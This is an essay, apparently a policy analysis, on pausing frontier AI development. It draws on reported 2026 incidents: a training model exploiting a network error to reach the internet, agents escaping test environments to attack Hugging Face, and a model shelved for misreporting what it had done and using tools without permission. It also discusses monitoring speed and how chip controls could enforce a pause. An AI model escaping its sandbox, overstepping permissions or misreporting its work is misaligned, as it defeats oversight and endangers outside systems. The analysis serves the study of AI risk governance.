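On 20 September a research model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access and sent a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's condition for restarting, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could have used that condition to tell whether it restarted too early.

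OpenAI later published more useful figures on its defences. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring caught the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. IT之家 reported that by November, staff could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

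Together these figures form part of a threat model because they compare how quickly agents did harm with how quickly people could have stopped them. In July the defenders would have had plenty of time. But the people who built the monitoring already knew what the July agents had done, and a more capable model might need much less than 30 hours.

Separately, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) says the company had planned an October debut. In comments to the Wall Street Journal quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped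 to train later models from the same base. Altman treated the decision as part of the normal course of business, which is fair, since the company chose not to sell a product that failed its tests. Jain told NPR that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but these reports give no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, July and August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
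|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical | Unauthorised actions by Claude models in outside tests | A model in training reached a public chatbot | Deception and overstepping in internal tests |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August; Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Training and testing of the most capable models for 11 days | The planned October release |
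| What continued | Smaller runs and tests | Lower-risk training | Work on less capable models | Plans to reuse the base model |
| Condition for resuming | New security controls; an unstated amount of evidence of alignment | Monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for testers | Confidence in additional safeguards | None given for this version |
| What the company published | Posts on pacing and on Astra; a technical report on the attack | New testing rules and the cheating experiment | Safety-case guidelines; later, details of monitoring | Reasons, in interviews and a statement |
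| Position in December 2026 | Over, with Astra released; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September | Tests and most training had resumed by 31 August | Over; OpenAI's policy is to train frontier models without live internet access | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November; AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra |

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* during the September halt. The paper proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models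 safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or public release.

Much of the proposal concerns who checks the case. As 卜淑情 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for a Chinese financial news site, someone outside the group that wrote the case would look for holes in it and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a priority alarm in time, training would stop automatically. The company would also have a plan to pause every run that relied on the case if someone found a flaw that might invalidate it.

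The dissenting report is a good answer to the worry that developers will write cases designed to pass, if whoever writes it can safely criticise a colleague's project. OpenAI would also hold senior leaders responsible for the case in their performance reviews, open it to internal oversight bodies, give auditors enough access to check it, and publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and an executive who uses it may delay a product the company is counting on.

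Events in October made it harder to know how well this would work. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are one side of a dispute, but if they are right, a dissenting report would be risky to write. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left at about the same time. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the company's culture more than a missing rule, because the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

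Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project doubts that safety cases are reliable enough yet for this role. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let work continue, so companies might carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval. He also expects companies to avoid tests in which their models might misbehave. His objection that such schemes block only the release of dangerous models applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which take effect during training. But any such scheme would suffer from the lack of a mature way to assess risk, which OpenAI partly acknowledges.

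### What is still missing

Of the parts of a full risk case, the documents from these pauses cover safeguards best. They name the system and the actor, and *Path to Astra* adds a capability threshold. They also give some evidence of how well particular defences work. Anthropic's experiment provides an early part of a pathway, from a badly scored task to an attack on infrastructure.

*Path to Astra* refers to "severe cyber harm" without saying how many deaths or how much damage that means, and its two pathways stop at the attack. Its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows whether the newer model behaves better, but not how much harm would happen without either model. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's post estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe or states what chance would be acceptable. A hospital could learn from these documents that developers are watching their agents more closely,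 but not whether its own risk had risen or fallen.

A safety case has to be a defensible argument, not just a list of precautions (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI claims that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm and lists evidence, but it doesn't explain why a 91.5% refusal rate, together with the other protections, should count as sufficient.

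### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, several months before its summer pause, Anthropic weakened its promises to stop development. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the requirement that the company guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, citing TIME, reports that the company now commits to delaying development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

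Anthropic's reason was that it couldn't make such commitments unilaterally. A developer that stops alone may fall behind rivals that take less care, and OpenAI made a similar argument for shared rules in November. This is a serious reason to want an agreement between companies, but a less convincing one for making a company's duty to stop depend on its place in the race, because a model that could kill a great many people is just as dangerous when a competitor has a better one. Anthropic also judges both conditions itself. When GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear lead and suggested that it hold back its largest models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. The new policy would require such restraint only if Anthropic also judged the danger significant.

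Anthropic's withdrawal of the pledge complicates the argument that pausing gets risks specified. The revision that dropped the pledge also introduced regular Risk Reports, and the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company therefore promised to describe its risks more fully even as it weakened its commitment to stop. It later stopped some work anyway, and in November it put off training its next model until at least January. Outsiders can't predict from the policy when it will make another such decision.

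### Did the stopping or the incidents do it?

The documents mostly deal with what had just gone wrong. OpenAI tightened its networks after agents had escaped through them, and Anthropic told testers to check for impossible tasks after such tasks had contributed to the July attack. Neither company's August posts described a pathway to a biological weapon. This suggests that the companies chose what to address based on the incidents. But they had also stopped hacking tests and risky training, and would have had to fix those before restarting even if no incident had made the news.

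Warnings alone seem to have achieved little. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that months before the July attack, two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the company added no security protocols. There had not yet been an attack or a halt, so the episode can't show which of them mattered.

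A smaller pause suggests how using a model and pausing it might work together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built for long tasks, which revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access. The pause probably gave people time to develop those tests. Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence for stopping because no public incident prompted it, although the company had already noticed serious faults in its training.

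Each company decided for itself when it had done enough to resume, so none of these pauses tested the strongest version of the argument, in which a developer needs someone else's permission. The pauses also lasted only days or weeks, which left little time for the expert work that a full risk case needs.

Frenkel and colleagues report that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. If one of them kept training after its incident while another company stopped, reviewers could compare what each had specified before and after, using the same list of risk-case parts. They would have to account for how severe the incidents were and for pressure from regulators. With so few companies, the result would only be suggestive.

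A developer could run a better experiment on its own small training runs. It could plant known faults in the scoring of each run, then choose at random which teams stop for two weeks and which continue. Both groups would get the same staff hours to write a risk case. A third group would stay stopped until an outside reviewer accepted its case. Reviewers who didn't know which group a team belonged to would count the planted faults it had found and the steps in its case that it had backed with evidence. If the first two groups did equally well, the benefit would probably come from the staff time, which a company can provide without stopping. If the third group did much better, that would support requiring an outsider's approval to train.

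## How much specification to require before stopping

A rule that nobody may train without an outsider's approval might get risks specified, but it would also hold up work that turns out to be harmless. Governments therefore have to decide how much of the danger anyone must spell out before they order a halt. It helps to write the decision as a sum. A pause pays if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe without the pause, r is the share of that probability the pause removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the pause. Say the loss is 1,000, in whatever units one likes, and the pause costs 10. Someone who puts the risk at 5% expects to lose 50, so the pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by a fifth. Someone at 20% needs it to cut the risk by only a twentieth. At 1% it would have to remove the whole risk, and below that no pause at this price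 is worth having.

Most of the public argument is about the probability of catastrophe (p), but a threat model matters at least as much for estimating how much of the risk a pause would remove (r). A halt to training would remove almost none of the danger that terrorists will make a virus with a model anyone can already download. It would remove nearly all of the danger that a much more capable model will escape from its developer, but only while the halt lasted. If nobody used that time to reduce the danger, the halt would only postpone it.

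### What a pause could teach

People may also want a pause because of what they would learn during it. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Going ahead leads to a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous and no loss if it is safe. Abandoning it leads to a loss of 100 either way, because people lose its benefits. With no further information, going ahead is better, because its expected loss is 50, while abandoning the technology means a certain loss of 100.

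If a pause always revealed the danger, people would abandon the technology only if it was dangerous. The expected loss would fall to 5% of 100, or 5, so the pause would be worth up to 45. If it revealed a real danger half the time and never raised a false alarm, the expected loss would be 27.5 and the pause would be worth 22.5. A pause that revealed nothing would have no value. If pausing itself caused a loss of 10, it would have to reveal a real danger at least 22% of the time to be worthwhile.

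False alarms lower these values because they make people give up something safe. A pause that stopped every dangerous technology but also stopped 47% of safe ones would be worth almost nothing.

The same sums give surprising results for people who start from other probabilities.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without a pause | Value of a pause that always reveals the danger | Value of one that reveals it half the time |
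|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Go ahead | 9 | 4.5 |
| 5% | Go ahead | 45 | 22.5 |
| 20% | Abandon | 80 | 0 |
| 50% | Abandon | 50 | 0 |

People who put the chance of disaster at 5% and at 50% would make opposite choices today, yet they would place nearly the same value on a pause that was sure to settle the question. They would disagree about a weaker test. If the test misses half of all real dangers, someone who starts at 50% still sees a one-in-three chance of disaster after an all-clear, and abandons the technology. The test would have to catch about 89% of real dangers for an all-clear to change her mind. Even if the test catches every danger, an alarm will persuade a sceptic who starts at 1% to stop only if fewer than about 9% of safe cases trigger one. The two sides can therefore agree to a pause without agreeing on the probability of disaster, as long as they agree on a test.

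People can also use a pause to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this benefit. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of keeping the current one running, which continues during a pause. By his formula, each month of pause lowers the total hazard by roughly

m × A − w

where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. If the research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

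In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Pausing for one month at the start lowers that chance by about three percentage points. Pausing for 12 months and moving the computing power for capability research into safety work lowers it to 15%. These results rest on assumptions, several of them from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

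### What the sums leave out

No one knows how large a loss to assign to extinction. If it is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a pause that itself causes a loss of 10 is justified at a risk of one in 10,000, even if it removes only a tenth of that risk. With a large enough loss, a person could justify halting almost anything. Supporters of a pause therefore need some reason to think the probability isn't vanishingly small, and a plausible mechanism is one such reason.

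Irreversibility is a better argument for caution than a very large number. A government can lift a pause next year, but nobody can undo an extinction, so it is reasonable to give something up to keep the choice open, provided that the pause really can end and that rivals don't make the choice for everyone in the meantime. The sums also hold only if a pause doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If it does, r is negative, and the pause isn't worth having even if it requires no sacrifice.

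### How a pause could backfire

In the 2023 online debate about pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that r might well be negative. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* quotes her list of likely side effects. Illegal labs would use hardware in countries that had not paused, and the least cautious researchers would go to work for those countries. Legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. The need for government approval would slow safety researchers down. Lifting the pause would become a culture war issue, and countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not.

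She also feared that capability would jump suddenly when a pause ended. Chips keep improving while training stops, so companies could restart with far more computing power, a problem known as compute overhang. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, companies would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause.

Belrose lists risk pathways without giving probabilities, so critics who ask for threat models should ask her for the same details. Some of her predictions would be easy to check. For example, governments could count how many researchers move abroad in the first six months of a pause. The overhang also depends on the rules for restarting. Gan calculates that after a year's wait, a laboratory could follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. A regulator would have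 to enforce that split against strong commercial pressure.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize thought a pause might never end, since other supposedly temporary halts, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, became permanent. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang all at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it. Alexander replied that treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because the treaties don't work, and that voters would turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops. His reply makes a world dictatorship look less likely, but it supports Barnett's other prediction, that the pause would collapse.

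Alexander opposed a permanent ban for his own reason: he thought that without AI, there was a more than 50% chance that humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century, which is higher than his estimates of the danger from AI. That figure is a guess and combines outcomes of very different severity. But anyone who wants a permanent ban has to account for the risk of facing other dangers without AI's help. Alexander thought short, well-timed pauses could improve the odds a lot without adding much to that risk.

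A short pause might not cost businesses much. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day and Intel's 6%, according to L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Analysts told the newspaper that companies could keep selling access to their current models, and one expected no material slowdown in growth. A long pause would disrupt larger spending plans. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in 11 months, much of it for years ahead. In Gan's scenario, customers lose between 4% and 13% of the value of five years of AI services under two plans that put safety research before development. Most people would accept that loss to avoid a 75% chance of catastrophe, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might not.

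### Whether a rival would catch up

The fear of falling behind discourages any company from pausing alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company should stop anyway, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume if the others don't follow. This limits how far the company falls behind and might persuade another to stop. But it could be hard to tell whether rivals have followed, so before pausing, the company should announce a date and the evidence it will accept.

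The same worry arises between countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese companies about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models, for instance by training on those models' answers. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. The evidence on copying is thin, and the estimate covers slower development and delayed releases, not a complete halt.

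If both countries agreed to stop, each would worry that the other was cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long such an agreement could last. It assumes that the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But if both keep adding chips during the pause, a country that secretly restarts will advance faster. After two years, it could catch up in less than six months, leaving the other side little time to respond. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more inspection, until the burden of inspection outweighs the agreement's value to one of the countries.

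In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. These dates depend on invented national values, but the reason for the deadline applies beyond this example, because a pause becomes harder to keep as the stock of chips that could be used to break it grows.

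### A pause built into the chips

Enforcement is also the main objection of Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink. Constantin reported that, at the panel where Hendrycks called for a pause, Hodak said a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he is right depends on how much computing power it takes to violate the ban. Inspectors can watch a few giant data centres without watching everyone's laptop. But training methods and chips are improving, and Alexander expects people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computing or accept that the pause was over.

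In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" that would control the chips instead of the people using them. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan has four parts:

1. Manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models.
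2. They make inference-only chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training, and manufacturers could restrict them to approved models.
3. Governments register the training chips that already exist and check that nobody is training frontier models on them.
4. Inference-only chips gradually replace the old ones.

In an article for Mint, three of the researchers wrote that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their argument is based on how few companies supply the chip industry's key equipment and parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and concludes that governments could halt production.

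Cheating would also be hard to hide, at least for now. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. To go well beyond that, a country would have to divert a similar number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. Sellers and tax offices also keep records of chips this expensive. This weakens Hodak's objection for the near future, since inspectors would be watching factories and large data centres, though very closely.

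The plan's supporters acknowledge serious gaps. Verification tools are unfinished, and the full ten years would require both the United States and China to want a pause. A poor count of existing chips could ruin the agreement, and the companies that own today's best models could become protected monopolies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new AI chips take years to design and make, and longer to displace older ones. It also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents. Such models are small by frontier standards, but if the method works for larger ones, there may be no giant data centre to inspect.

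The hardwired pause would remove much of the reason for Gan's deadline, because the number of training chips would stop growing and later shrink. It would not address the misuse of existing models, and it could make a pause less informative, since much safety research involves training. The researchers therefore suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where people could use training chips for declared work. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) wants researchers to keep other options open, such as checking that each training run stays within an agreed limit. Such checks are technically harder but would let some training continue.

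### When to trigger a pause

Defenders of conditional pauses want to wait until there are more capable models to study and clearer evidence of danger. Alexander describes a "surgical pause" that begins just before dangerous AI arrives and ends just before a rival catches up. He adds that people may not be able to tell when either moment has come.

If AI speeds up its own development, later capability gains come faster than earlier ones. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. The table applies his formula to governments that need different amounts of time to confirm a warning, agree on a response and enforce it.

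| Time needed to stop | Latest month to begin | Capability gain by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 | 75% |
| 3 months | 15 | 49% |
| 6 months | 12 | 29% |
| 12 months | 6 | 10% |

A government that needs a year to impose a pause must act when AI has made only a tenth of the gain, while its evidence is still weak. A company can stop one of its own training runs in minutes, so it can wait for stronger evidence. The two should therefore use different triggers, even if they fear the same event.

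Gan's model also gives a reason not to wait until the last moment. Late in the period, each extra month with a dangerous model does more harm than a month of ordinary safety research can offset, and from about month 16 a pause raises the total risk. Some assumptions favour waiting. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what people learned early stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is around month nine. But starting then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting at once, which is a small gain for the risk of starting too late.

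Governments could decide when to stop by the time left before models become dangerous, instead of by capability. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took this approach, with limits meant to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. An AI version would stop development while the fastest route from permitted models to dangerous ones still took longer than detecting and stopping a violation. This would require specifying the dangerous capability and estimating both times, but not describing how the catastrophe would end.

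The power to stop may also weaken while people wait. *How to Catch a GPU* judges secret factories for frontier chips infeasible today, but expects them to become feasible as dangerous training needs less computing power. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new chips is much easier than tracking those already sold. Even a government that isn't convinced of the danger can start keeping records of chips now, since that information is hard to recover later.

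### How much is enough

Cowen's demand for a published formal model and Marcus's demand for a complete account of how AI would cause extinction would be excessive for a six-week halt to one training run, but not unreasonable for a permanent ban on the technology. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares think their general premises are enough to justify a worldwide halt, while PauseAI would require developers to show that their systems are safe.

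Some proposals fall between these positions. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and to slow it only if it passes that threshold. They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm. In the meantime, they recommend preparations that would be useful or cheap even if the danger never appears, such as better verification technology. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a pause as a stopgap, which governments could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. That rule needs almost no threat model. Another of the group's options, a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, would require assessors to estimate the risk reliably, which they can't do with current methods.

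The burden should rise with the cost of the decision and with how hard it is to reverse.

| Decision | Main costs | What to specify first | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare to pause | Chip records, inspectors, research | Which systems and chips a halt would cover | Whether the danger is real |
| Pause for weeks or months | Delay; perhaps some of a lead | The actor, the early steps, and a question that people can answer in the time | The final steps; a precise probability |
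| Pause for years | Lost benefits, inspection, possible cheating | A range of probabilities, the share of risk removed, and how inspectors would catch a violation in time | The exact route to the worst outcome |
| Ban permanently | All future benefits; control of ever cheaper computing | Why the danger exceeds the benefits, and why no later discovery could change that | The exact route, if the evidence for the general premises is strong |

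A partial threat model can be enough to justify a short pause, because one purpose of the pause is to find the missing parts. In the example above, a pause that costs 10 and always reveals the danger is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk between about 1% and 90%. Supporters do need a plan for learning something, because if they call for a six-month stop without saying what question it should answer, nobody will be able to tell at the end whether it was worth it.

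A long pause needs a firmer estimate of the risk than a short one, because the losses from delay keep growing and researchers may learn less as the pause goes on. Supporters also have to show that the pause would remove most of the risk they have described, despite rivals, hidden chips and existing models. If they can't, they may still have a good case for a pause of a few months.

A permanent ban prevents anyone from using later discoveries to make a better choice. In the invented example, abandoning the technology at once is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 10%, and even then a pause that could settle the question might be better. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to show both that the danger is large and that further research won't make it acceptable, which nobody has come close to showing for AI. They would have less to prove if a later government could repeal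 the ban, but Barnett's examples suggest they shouldn't count on repeal.
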